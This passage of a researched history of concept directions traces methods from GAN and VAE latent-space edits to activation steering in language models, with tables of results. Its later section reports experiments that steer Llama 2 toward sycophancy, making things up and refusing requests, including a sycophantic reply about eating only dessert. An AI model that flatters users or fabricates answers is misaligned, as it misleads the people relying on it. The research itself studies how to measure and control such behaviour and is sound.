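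Many directions found without labels have no clear meaning. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to judge 150 SeFa directions in a model of street scenes. Only 63 visibly changed the picture, and 36 of those were meaningful. These figures assume that the caption of their table swaps the two counts, as it seems to, since there would otherwise be more meaningful directions than visible changes.

The name given to a direction can also be wrong for pictures that nobody checked. Härkönen and colleagues found a BigGAN direction that made pictures bluer, which looked like winter in some kinds of scene and night in others. If researchers look through hundreds of directions and publish only the best, readers can't tell how many failed. Voynov and Babenko avoided this by having people judge every direction.

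Naming a few dozen directions is still far less work than labelling thousands of photographs, but one can't choose which concepts turn up, as the missing eyeglasses show. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) automates the naming for text. It runs PCA on a language model's activations over 30 sampled outputs, keeps the top two components, and has another language model label them.

### Why pictures alone can't settle which directions are right

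*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a limit on learning disentangled representations without labels. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers corresponds to one factor of the picture, such as size or brightness.

The simplest case has two independent Gaussian latent numbers, z₁ for size and z₂ for brightness. Define two new numbers:

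u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A generator that converts them back to z₁ and z₂ and then draws as before will produce the same pictures equally often, but changing u₁ changes both size and brightness. Someone who sees only the pictures can't know which pair is the "real" one. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such alternatives exist for every prior with a density and independent coordinates, including uniform priors. In each alternative, every new number depends on every old one.

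So a method that recovers the right factors must rely on labels or on built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data. The theorem doesn't imply that useful directions are rare or that no assumption works. The label-free methods all have a built-in assumption. GANSpace and SeFa rely on the assumption that important concepts cause large changes, and Voynov and Babenko's method relies on the assumption that concepts are easy to tell apart.

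These methods also start from a finished generator, while the theorem is about learning from pictures. If the latent space were rotated, as in the example, SeFa would still find the same changes to the pictures, because A would change too and the eigenvectors would rotate with the space. But the largest change isn't guaranteed to look like a single concept to a human viewer.

Locatello's group also trained more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of VAE designed for disentanglement and seven datasets. The kind of VAE explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The kind of VAE and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point of training. The group found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. These results are a reason to check that a finding holds for more than one trained model, though they don't carry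 over directly to searches in a finished GAN.

### From z to w

The search for directions also depends on the layer one searches. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that the input z has to be entangled. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. Every draw from the prior must give a plausible picture, so no region of z can correspond to long-haired men, and the directions for gender and hair length have to bend around the missing combination.

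StyleGAN therefore passes z through a small network of eight layers, which turns it into w, another vector of 512 numbers. No fixed distribution constrains w, so the space of all w, called W, can leave the corner for long-haired men empty and keep the directions straight. At each layer, StyleGAN computes a scale s and a shift t for every feature map from w, and replaces the map's activations x with

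s × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + t

Karras's group tested the argument with two measurements. For perceptual path length, they divided the path between two random vectors into tiny steps and measured how much the picture changed at each step, using a network fitted to human judgments of similarity. For separability, they measured how well a flat boundary in the latent space predicted each of CelebA's 40 properties.

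| Generator | Space | Path length (lower is better) | Separability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | z | 412 | 10.8 |
| Traditional, with the extra network | z | 896 | 170 |
| Traditional, with the extra network | W | 325 | 6.5 |
| StyleGAN without the extra network | z | 284 | 9.9 |
| StyleGAN | W | 234 | 3.8 |

W did better than z in both types of generator. Adding the extra network made z much worse, raising its score from 10.8 to 170, which fits the idea that z can be tangled as long as a later space separates the properties. The increase is less dramatic than it looks because the score is the exponential of a sum over 40 properties, and that sum only about doubled.

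W has no prior to check an edit against, but one can sample typical vectors w by starting from random z. Härkönen and colleagues did this and found a simple distribution, in which each component had a single peak and the components were nearly independent. The safe range of edits still varied a lot between components. Pictures became unrealistic beyond about two standard deviations along the first ten or so, while a later component for face roundness worked up to 20 standard deviations.

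### A separate vector for each layer, or a number for each feature map

The best layer to edit depends on the concept. StyleGAN normally feeds the same w to all 18 layers, but each layer can take its own. The space of these combinations, W+, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions, and GANSpace's edits to chosen layers are moves in this space. Karras's group showed what the layers control by replacing some of one face's vectors with those of a second face. Replacing the vectors for the coarsest layers transferred the second face's pose, face shape and glasses. The middle layers transferred smaller features, such as whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers mainly transferred colours.

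Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the 9,088 scales that StyleGAN2 computes from w for individual feature maps, and called the space of these scales StyleSpace. To compare the latent spaces, they generated 500,000 faces, scored them with 40 classifiers, and tested how well the numbers in each space predict the scores. Disentanglement is high if each number helps predict at most one property, and completeness is high if each property depends on at most one number.

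| Test | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| First | W | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| First | StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Second | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Second | StyleSpace | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The second test used different pictures, so its scores can't be compared with those from the first, but StyleSpace did best in both. These measures look only at single coordinates, while a concept vector can point in any direction. Rotating W could change its scores even though it would still contain the same directions. The table therefore shows that StyleSpace has meaningful axes, which makes searching easier, but it doesn't rule out good directions in W.

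Wu and colleagues also edited faces by changing single StyleSpace numbers. To find which number to change, they averaged the StyleSpace vectors of faces with a property, subtracted the average of all faces, and looked for numbers that differed strongly and consistently. This is close to a difference of means, but it needs only 10 to 30 examples. Sixteen of 26 properties had at least one number that controlled them, while the other ten, including "young" and "high cheekbones", had none.

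The StyleSpace group compared their method's side effects with those of GANSpace and InterFaceGAN for gender, grey hair and lipstick. They made each method raise a classifier's score for the property by the same amount, then measured the average change in its scores for all other properties. StyleSpace had the smallest side effects for all three. The comparison covered only properties that a single number could control, which excludes concepts like youth.

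### Faithful copies are harder to edit

To edit a real photograph, one first has to find a latent vector that reproduces it, which is easier in the larger spaces. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) found that a StyleGAN trained on faces can reproduce any type of picture if one searches in W+, but only the vectors for faces were meaningful enough to edit. W+ has 9,216 free numbers, so the search can find a combination that reproduces a picture the generator would never generate from a random latent vector.

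A search in W+ can combine up to 18 different vectors w in one picture, one per layer. StyleGAN was not trained on such combinations, since it generated 90% of its training outputs from two vectors and the rest from one. Karras and colleagues measured how the number of vectors affects the pictures using FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is higher when they differ more. FID rose from 4.4 with one vector to 5.1 with two and 9.0 with four.

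Wu's group fitted photographs in all three spaces and compared the results by eye. StyleSpace gave the most accurate copies, followed by W+ and then W, but the order was reversed for how natural the edits looked. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) found the same trade-off and trained an encoder to keep its vectors close to W, which made the copies less exact but the edits better. In *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022), running the search for more steps also made the copy more accurate but harder to edit, perhaps because the search overfits to the one picture.

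As a compromise, Wu's group used an encoder for a first estimate and then improved it with 50 steps of search instead of a few thousand. This removed most of the encoder's visible errors, and the edits still looked natural.

### Editing the activations themselves

A StyleSpace number is already close to the activations, because it rescales one feature map across the whole picture. Two years earlier, in GAN Dissection, Bau and colleagues had changed feature maps directly and could limit the change to a chosen part of the picture. Their method needs no labels for the generated pictures, but it finds only objects that its pixel-labelling network can recognise. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short account of the same work, also describes finding the feature maps that cause visible defects and switching them off.

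By the end of 2018, image researchers were changing networks' internal activations as well as the generator's input. Radford's group had switched off feature maps in 2015, Upchurch's group had edited a classifier's activations in 2016, and Bau's group had measured the causal effect of such interventions. All three came before researchers began adding steering vectors to the activations of transformer language models.

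## How did the idea pass from image generators to text models?

Activation steering closely resembles image research from before 2019, but what researchers wrote about earlier work is better evidence of influence than resemblance. Here, earlier work counts as a source if researchers wrote that they took an idea from it, a precedent if they only listed it as related, and a similarity if they didn't mention it. Image research was a source for the first latent spaces of sentences, but the people who did arithmetic on sentences mostly credited word vectors. The group that later steered the language model GPT-2-XL cited the face experiments as precedents.

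### A latent space for sentences

In 2015 most language models were recurrent neural networks, which process one word at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. They have no single vector for a whole sentence. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) added one by adapting the VAE so that the encoder reads a sentence instead of a picture and the decoder writes a sentence.

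Bowman's group wrote that it was "drawing inspiration from recent successes in modeling images", as well as handwriting and speech, and cited an image generator called DRAW. This is the clearest statement that work on images influenced work on text. *Generating Sentences from Disentangled Syntactic and Semantic Spaces* (2019) also says that Kingma and Welling proposed the VAE for images and Bowman's group brought it to language. But the group borrowed only the architecture, not the latent arithmetic. Its paper came out in the same month as Radford's paper on DCGAN, doesn't cite it, and contains nothing like a smile vector.

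Text caused a problem that image VAEs had mostly avoided. The image decoders of the time generated each pixel independently, so they had to get their information from the latent vector. A sentence decoder also receives the previous words as input, and can predict the next one fairly well from those alone. Since the KL term penalises any information in the latent vector, training usually produced a vector that carried no information about the sentence.

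To remedy this, Bowman's group phased in the KL penalty gradually and hid some of the previous words from the decoder during training. In a test on news text, when the decoder received all the previous words, the KL term made up only 2 of a total loss of 101 (lower is better, and an ordinary language model scored 100). With no previous words, the KL term rose to 15, which means the latent vector held more information, but the model predicted the text less well and the total loss rose to 125.

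The group examined the latent space by decoding points along straight lines between sentences. In an ordinary autoencoder, trained without the KL term, the path from a sentence about groceries to one about horses passed through "horses are to buy any animal". The VAE's path from "he was silent for a long moment" to "it was my turn" went through "it was dark and cold", and every step was grammatical. The evidence is a few printed examples, like the rows of faces in the image papers.

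They also noticed that sentences with similar syntax but opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar encodings. This is a problem for a sentiment vector, because a difference of means is only useful if the two groups' encodings are separate.

### Vectors for tense and sentiment

In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) computed concept vectors for sentences. (Tianxiao Shen is not the Shen who introduced InterFaceGAN.) They started from an adversarial autoencoder, which replaces the VAE's KL term with a discriminator trained to distinguish encoded sentences from random draws from the prior.

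"Educating Text Autoencoders" (2020) proved that training doesn't push an adversarial autoencoder to place similar sentences near each other if its networks are powerful enough. The model can assign the training sentences to latent points at random and still reproduce every one. An experiment with 500 strings of zeros and ones, grouped in five clusters, confirmed this. The model reconstructed all the strings perfectly but mixed up the clusters in its latent space, so a small step there could lead to an unrelated string.

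The remedy was to delete words at random from each sentence and train the model to restore the original. If the training data contains "the food was great" and "the food was awful", both become "the food was" when they lose their last word, so they share one encoding. The decoder has to give both original sentences a fair probability from that encoding, which is easier if the encodings of the full sentences are close to it. The group called this a denoising adversarial autoencoder, and cited earlier researchers who had used denoising to learn representations of images and to generate them.

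Next, they computed a tense vector as the difference between the mean latent vectors of 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences from Yelp reviews. They used it to change the tense of new sentences.

| Model | Tense changed | Overlap with the original (BLEU) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder with denoising | 50.3% | 54.3 | 32.0 |
| VAE with a weakened KL penalty | 49.0% | 43.5 | 44.4 |
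| Adversarial autoencoder without denoising | 9.7% | 82.2 | 37.4 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity measures how well a separate language model predicts a text, and a lower number suggests more natural text. The model without denoising has the highest overlap only because it mostly left the tense unchanged. In a human evaluation of 200 sentences, the denoising model successfully changed the tense in 45% of the cases the evaluators could judge, compared with 31% for the VAE.

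A sentiment vector, also made from 100 sentences of each kind, showed what a larger coefficient costs:

| Coefficient | Sentiment changed | Overlap with the original (BLEU) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| 2 | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

With a coefficient of 1, "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" became "the food is tremendous and fresh". With a coefficient of 2, it became "the food is gigantic". Pictures in the early face papers showed the same trade-off between changing a property and keeping the rest, but the papers didn't measure it. An older model trained with sentiment labels changed 81.7% of the sentences, with an overlap of 12.4 and a perplexity of 38.4, so its text was more natural than the vector's at a similar success rate.

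Tianxiao Shen's group used the same method that Larsen and White used on faces, but introduced it with the word-vector example of king, man, woman and queen. They asked whether the structure that Mikolov had found in word vectors also appears in the latent space of sentences. Their arithmetic therefore came from word vectors, not from the smile vector it resembles.

*Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation* (2024) still used this method, citing Shen's group. It tested a new model's latent space with a sentiment vector computed from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. The researchers tried coefficients from 1 upwards and reported the best one, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would with a coefficient fixed in advance.

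### One vector per sentence in a frozen model

A sentence autoencoder has to be trained for the purpose. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, asked whether an existing language model could do the decoder's job with its weights frozen. They had no encoder, so they searched for a vector z that would make the model write a given sentence. With h for the hidden state, x for a word and f for the model's own computation, they changed each step to

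new h = f(old h + z, x)

and adjusted z to make the target sentence as probable as possible. This is the same kind of search that finds the latent vector of a photograph in a finished GAN.

Their largest model had two layers of 1,024 units and was trained on 50 million sentences of news. It reproduced 99% of the tokens in 100 new sentences when z had 4,096 numbers, but only 12.5% when z had 128. It did almost as well on transcripts of talks, which are very different from news. Random strings of tokens were much harder to reproduce once they were longer than about 25 tokens, which suggests that z relied on what the model had learned about language and didn't simply store the sentence.

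The group compared its work to the sentence VAE, which Bowman had also co-written, and to generative latent optimization, an image-generation method that learns a latent vector for each training picture. The group wrote only that its approach "resembles" or "relates to" these methods, so they count as precedents rather than confirmed influences. It mentioned that one could interpolate between sentences in the new space, but didn't try it.

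In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters moved the search to a transformer. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. They again looked for one vector per sentence, and tested where in the network to add it. The scores below measure how closely the model's output matches the target sentence, with 100 meaning a perfect copy.

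| Where they added the vector | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, before the first layer | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the final output step | 6.7 | – |

Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The vector worked almost perfectly in the middle of the network but failed at the embeddings and after the last layer. The group suspected that the embeddings contain only low-level information about words, and that after the last layer too little computation remains to turn one vector into a sentence.

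The search was also stable. For 63 of 64 sentences, all eight random starting points led to vectors that reproduced the sentence. The eight vectors for a sentence lay close together, and their average still reproduced it with a score of 99.4.

The group then computed a sentiment vector by averaging these sentence vectors over 100 Yelp sentences from each sentiment class and subtracting one average from the other. They added a multiple of this sentiment vector to the vector of each sentence they wanted to change.

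The results were comparable to those of Tianxiao Shen's denoising model and an autoencoder trained with sentiment labels, and remained competitive with only 10 sentences per class. Methods based on machine translation did much better, but they used more data and a different test set.

In one example, "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same at a coefficient of 1 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. In another, "the taste is excellent!" stayed the same at 1, became a repetitive string about a bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. The group found that larger coefficients often produced repeated words, and that making a sentence positive worked better than making it negative.

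Random sampling works less well in this space than in an image generator's latent space. The group measured the mean and variance of each coordinate across 4,000 sentence vectors, drew 24 random vectors from a Gaussian with the same means and variances, and decoded them. Only five gave complete sentences, and the rest gave single tokens or phrases. An image generator can usually decode a random draw from its prior because it was trained on such draws. GPT-2 was not trained with steering vectors, and a Gaussian fitted afterwards was a poor guide to which vectors would work.

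Subramani's paper names sentence autoencoders, including Tianxiao Shen's, among the successes that led the group to edit hidden states. Its account of earlier work doesn't mention image generators, so their influence on this line of research was indirect. Bowman's group took the VAE from image research, later researchers built sentence autoencoders that supported arithmetic, and Subramani's group looked for the same abilities in a model not trained for editing.

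In the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), Subramani wrote that the 2022 paper coined the term "steering vector" and was the first to show that one can steer a language model towards a concept while it runs. The second claim is too broad, because Plug and Play Language Models, a method from 2019, had already steered topic and sentiment by changing activations. The claim is more defensible if limited to reusable concept vectors computed as a difference of means in a pretrained transformer. Subramani also wrote that a single direction could flip sentiment "reliably", which is more generous than the 2022 paper's own account, which describes repeated words.

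The term "steering vector" has also changed its meaning since 2022, when it meant a vector that made the model write one particular sentence. Most researchers now use it for a vector that pushes any text towards a concept. Subramani's arithmetic changed the vector found for a sentence, so every edit began with a search for that vector. Later methods add the concept vector directly to the activations for whatever text the model is processing.

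### Goh's thought vectors

Gabriel Goh applied one method to both an image generator and a text generator in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, which later authors date to 2016 or 2017. A "thought vector" here is the latent vector between an encoder and a decoder. The image generator was a VAE trained on CelebA faces. The text generator was a photo-captioning system, according to *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018).

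Goh used sparse coding, which assumes that each latent vector is approximately the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of vectors:

latent vector ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … , with most of the coefficients s equal to zero

One face's latent vector might be 1.2 times a "smile" entry plus 0.8 times a "glasses" entry, with no other entries from the dictionary. The K-SVD algorithm learns the entries from many latent vectors without labels, and a person then works out what each entry does. Unlike the directions that PCA finds, the entries needn't be at right angles to each other, and there can be more of them than the latent space has dimensions.

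In the captioning system, one entry controlled whether the caption described one object or several, so changing its coefficient switched the caption between a single airplane and a group of airplanes. The experiment edited generated text through a latent vector several years before steering in transformers. But the vector came from a photograph, and the network had learned to turn it into a description, so the experiment is closer to face editing than to changing the activations of a general language model.

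Goh cited earlier work that had found sparse structure in word vectors. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* then took up Goh's argument and applied sparse coding to a sentence autoencoder, so Goh's work is a documented source for at least one study of text. The group that steered GPT-2-XL also discussed Goh's work, but as a precedent rather than a source.

### Cheese in a maze

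The GPT-2-XL work followed directly from a study of a non-generative network. In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and others studied a convolutional network that takes a picture of a maze as input and moves a mouse through it. Other researchers had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network on mazes with cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Turner's group wanted to change this behaviour without further training, and wrote in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that they had "algebraically modified" the network's goals.

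Turner defined a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze twice:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

When the group subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse ignored the cheese. This had to happen for the picture that supplied the vector, because subtracting the difference from the activations with cheese leaves the activations without cheese. More informatively, the vector also worked when the mouse had moved to another square and, to a substantial degree, in other mazes.

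The group made the "top-right vector" by comparing a maze that had an added path to the top-right corner with the same maze without that path. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner. Using both vectors at once made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

Adding the cheese vector had little effect, as did subtracting the top-right vector, and doubling the top-right vector didn't strengthen its effect. Smile vectors, by contrast, usually work in both directions, and their effect grows with the coefficient, at least up to a point.

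The cheese vector resembles White's blur vector more than the usual smile vector, because each comes from two inputs that differ in only one thing, so everything else cancels. There is no record that White's blur experiment suggested the design, so this appears to be a similarity rather than an influence.

### What the GPT-2-XL group wrote about faces

Later in 2023, largely the same people added vectors to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Turner had the idea and led the work. They made each vector by running the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They presented this as a continuation of the maze experiments, in which they had already added vectors to a network's activations, so the maze network is the best-documented source of the method.

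Turner, Thiergart and colleagues discussed the image work under related research in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They wrote that computer vision had "long demonstrated" that derived vectors can steer image generation, and gave the smile edits of Larsen and White as the most famous case. They described these edits as "shifting activations", which is slightly imprecise because Larsen and White both changed the latent vector at the generator's input, not the activations inside it. They then mentioned analogies between word vectors as a similar result in text.

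The group had written more about earlier research when it first announced the work. It called Larsen's approach "similar to ours", credited White with naming the smile vector, and discussed Deep Feature Interpolation, Reed's analogy networks and Goh's thought vectors. It also acknowledged that there was a great deal of earlier work on generative models.

The GPT-2-XL group named two main differences between its work and White's. White had worked with images and averaged over many examples, while the group worked with text and used a single pair of prompts. The group also noted that Reed had trained his networks specifically for this kind of arithmetic. It named no difference from Deep Feature Interpolation, the most similar of the image methods it cited. Like the GPT-2-XL group, Upchurch's group had added a difference of activations to the middle layers of a network that nobody had trained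 for editing.

White's balanced smile vector changed a face's smile without making the face more or less male. Turner took this as evidence that steering a language model could be just as narrow. A "be nice" vector should not change other behaviour if niceness is the only consistent difference between the prompts and the model represents it separately.

The record shows only that smile vectors were a precedent for the method; the group never wrote that they inspired it. The group clearly knew about smile vectors by the time it announced the GPT-2-XL results, but there is no record of whether Turner had them in mind when making the first cheese vector. A list of related work is weak evidence either way, because researchers often search the literature after their experiments and rarely explain where an idea came from.

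The group treated Subramani's 2022 paper as the closest earlier work and cited it for the term "steering vector". It said the main difference was that Subramani's method searches for each vector by gradient descent, while the group's method needs only a subtraction. It therefore claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding activation vectors found without gradient descent. The claim is narrow but fair, since Subramani also made a sentiment vector by subtraction, but from vectors found by gradient descent.

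Later accounts make the connection to images sound more direct. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) trace the concept of steering to GANs and VAEs in *From Weights to Activations*, a survey of ways to adapt language models. Their general account is reasonable, but the citations are imprecise. For VAEs, they cite Radford's 2015 paper, which introduced DCGAN, a GAN. For edits to facial expressions, they cite a 2017 paper by Bau and colleagues, although Bau's experiments on GANs came out in 2018 and dealt with objects such as trees and doors. They cite neither Larsen nor White in that passage. The survey is evidence of how researchers now tell the history, but not that the inventors of steering got the idea from images.

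### Influences from within language research

Word vectors are the most likely common ancestor. Mikolov's analogies were the model for Radford's and Larsen's arithmetic on faces and for Tianxiao Shen's arithmetic on sentences, and Turner's group cited them too. Some of the resemblance between smile vectors and steering vectors therefore comes from a shared origin in text, and could exist even if neither had led to the other.

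Radford also worked on both pictures and text. In 2017, two years after DCGAN, Radford and others reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. As Ostermann and colleagues describe it, fixing that activation at a chosen value pushed the generated text towards the corresponding sentiment. This is activation steering with a vector that has only one non-zero number. Neither Subramani's group nor Turner's discussed it among their influences, so its connection to their methods is only a similarity. Radford was later the first author of the GPT-2 paper too, but that isn't evidence that the idea of concept vectors passed from image generators to text models through Radford's work.

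Plug and Play Language Models, or PPLM, came closer to the later methods. As a language model writes, PPLM repeatedly changes the model's activations to raise the score of a separate classifier that recognises, say, positive text. It can steer towards anything a classifier can recognise, but it doesn't produce a fixed vector that can be reused with other prompts. Subramani and colleagues gave PPLM as one of their reasons for editing hidden states, and Turner and colleagues called it an "early antecedent". Its name recalls Plug & Play Generative Networks, an earlier method that used a classifier to guide an image generator, so the idea may also have passed from image generators to text models through PPLM.

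Task arithmetic, which appeared shortly before the maze experiments, applies the same subtraction to a model's weights. One trains a copy of the model further on some task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

task vector = weights after training − weights before training

Adding a task vector to the original model gives it a new skill, and subtracting one can weaken an unwanted skill, such as writing toxic text. Turner described the method as a "dual" of activation addition because it changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Task vectors are a precedent for steering vectors, but each one requires a training run, while a steering vector can come from two short prompts.

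According to Turner and colleagues, Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method around the same time. Li's group trained simple classifiers to find the parts of a language model whose activations differed between true and false statements, then shifted those activations to make the model more truthful. That two groups developed such similar methods within months suggests that anyone working on the internals of language models could have had the idea. Word analogies, PPLM and Subramani's sentiment vector had all been published by then, and a language researcher could have combined them without having seen a smile vector.

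## How is a steering vector for a language model made, and how well does it work?

Activation addition, which Turner's group used on GPT-2-XL, needs only two short prompts, and the vector is the model's activations on one minus its activations on the other. Later methods average over many examples or train the vector. Researchers have since compared several of them with simply prompting the model for the desired behavior.

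### "Love" minus "Hate", step by step

To make GPT-2-XL's text more loving, Turner and colleagues did the following:

1. Take two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". GPT-2-XL turns each into two tokens, a marker for the start of the text and the word itself. If one prompt has fewer tokens than the other, pad it on the right.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before layer 6 of 48. This gives 1,600 numbers for each token.
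3. Subtract the "Hate" numbers from the "Love" numbers, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient of 5.
5. Run the model on the text to be steered, pause before layer 6, add the result to the first token positions, and let the remaining layers run.

Given "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally continued with "you're a coward". With the vector added, it continued with "you're a wonderful person".

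The model processes text from left to right, so the activations for the starting marker don't depend on the word after it. They are the same for both prompts, and subtracting them leaves zero. The vector therefore directly changes only the second position, which in this sentence is the word "I". It still influences "hate" and the words the model generates, because attention lets later tokens draw on the altered activations for "I".

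The subtraction matters. When the group added the activations for "Love" alone, with a coefficient of 10, the text was rather unloving.

### Testing the wedding vector

For most of its measurements, the group used a wedding vector, made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". If the vector works, adding it should help the model predict text about weddings, which would lower its perplexity on that text. The group tested this on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". Perplexity fell on the wedding sentences and hardly changed on the others.

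The effect depended on the layer. When the group added the vector before layer 6, over 90% of continuations contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering. Adding it at later layers had less effect. But adding it before layer 9 also made the model worse at predicting unrelated text. Adding it at layers 10 to 17 lowered perplexity on wedding text without this harm.

One might suspect that the vector is just a roundabout way of inserting the word "weddings" into the prompt. The group compared the two and divided each perplexity by that of the unmodified model:

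| | Wedding sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector before layer 16 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Putting "weddings" before the sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Steering and inserting a word into the prompt both made wedding text more predictable, but the inserted word also raised perplexity on unrelated text by 13%, so the two methods aren't equivalent. The table doesn't show that steering beats prompting, since nobody would prompt a model with one stray word, as the group acknowledged.

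Another test used "Anger" minus "Calm", which produced angry text when the group recorded the vector before layer 20 and added it there. Adding a vector made from the two words' raw token embeddings at the same place had little or no effect. Raw embeddings are much shorter than layer-20 activations, which could explain part of this. However, a vector from layer 2, scaled up to the normal length, also worked less well than the one from layer 20, so the layers in between evidently add something that matters for anger.

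The group also added random vectors as long as the anger vector, and they barely changed the text.

### Sentiment and toxicity

For sentiment, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a film review and tried to make it continue with the opposite opinion. A classifier judged the result. Disfluency below is the continuation's perplexity under a separate language model, so lower is better.

| Method | Negative to positive | Disfluency | Positive to negative | Disfluency |
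|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 44.5% | 9.4 | 17.5% | 9.0 |
| OPT, prompted | 36.5% | 50.9 | 30.7% | 53.5 |
| OPT, activation addition | 56.4% | 21.0 | 43.2% | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 41.7% | 6.1 | 13.8% | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-3, activation addition | 66.9% | 15.2 | 26.8% | 8.6 |
| PREADD-S | 62.4% | 67.1 | 63.1% | 68.4 |
| FUDGE | 55.1% | 22.7 | 53.2% | 25.1 |

PREADD-S and FUDGE are earlier methods that adjust a model's next-word probabilities instead of its activations. Turner and colleagues claimed that activation addition was the best method for turning negative reviews positive, which is true for LLaMA-3 but not for the older OPT. They also wrote that only one method was better at turning positive reviews negative, and that its text was much less fluent. That describes PREADD-S, but FUDGE was also better, with almost the same fluency as activation addition. The vectors clearly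 shift sentiment, but the evidence that they do so better than other methods is weaker than Turner and colleagues suggest.

Steering reduced toxicity only slightly, lowering the average score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3. Prompting OPT to be less toxic raised its score to 0.200. But OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so prompting looks worse here than it would with a chatbot.

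To check for side effects, the group tested the model on 29,774 general-knowledge sentences with the wedding vector added, and its answers were about as accurate as without it.

### What activation addition couldn't do

The group spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French. Steering with the activations for "Je m'appelle" minus those for "My name is" produced English text about an "appelle" that was a mare. A vector meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced gibberish. In general, the vectors could make a subject or mood more likely but could not make the model follow a rule of the form "if this, then that".

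The printed examples also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The group chose the best of three continuations for each example, and it left out one of twelve vectors because all three of its continuations were unimpressive. However, the group explained how it chose the examples and published the rest.

### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts differs in more than the intended concept, just as two faces do. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore used hundreds of pairs. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activations at the letter, took the difference within each pair, and averaged the differences. The subtraction cancels the content of the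 question, and the averaging cancels the difference between the letters A and B if each is the "positive" answer about equally often, which is the same principle as White's balanced smile vector.

Pairs for a style are usually less closely matched. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request for a professional email about the quarter's results, paired with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The two requests differ in medium and reader as well as formality.

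Panickssery's group added the vector at every position after the user's question, including each token the model generated. They tested a vector for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users regardless of the facts. When Llama 2 was asked whether people should eat only dessert, its answer called this a great idea with the vector added, and warned about sugar and fat with the vector subtracted.

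The group also measured how much probability the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing each of seven behaviours, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions) that asked for the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring a small reward now | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
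| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusing requests | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector did better than the prompt for four of the seven behaviours, and adding it to the prompt helped for five. Sycophancy moved slightly in the wrong direction, despite the dessert example. The test questions had the same A-or-B format as those used to make the vectors, which probably favoured the vectors. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a more thorough search might have found better prompts.

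They reported little damage to the model's general knowledge. On questions with two options, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would give 0.5, so the largest fall, from 0.63 to 0.57, removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing, though most of the changes were much smaller.

### Concepts without an opposite

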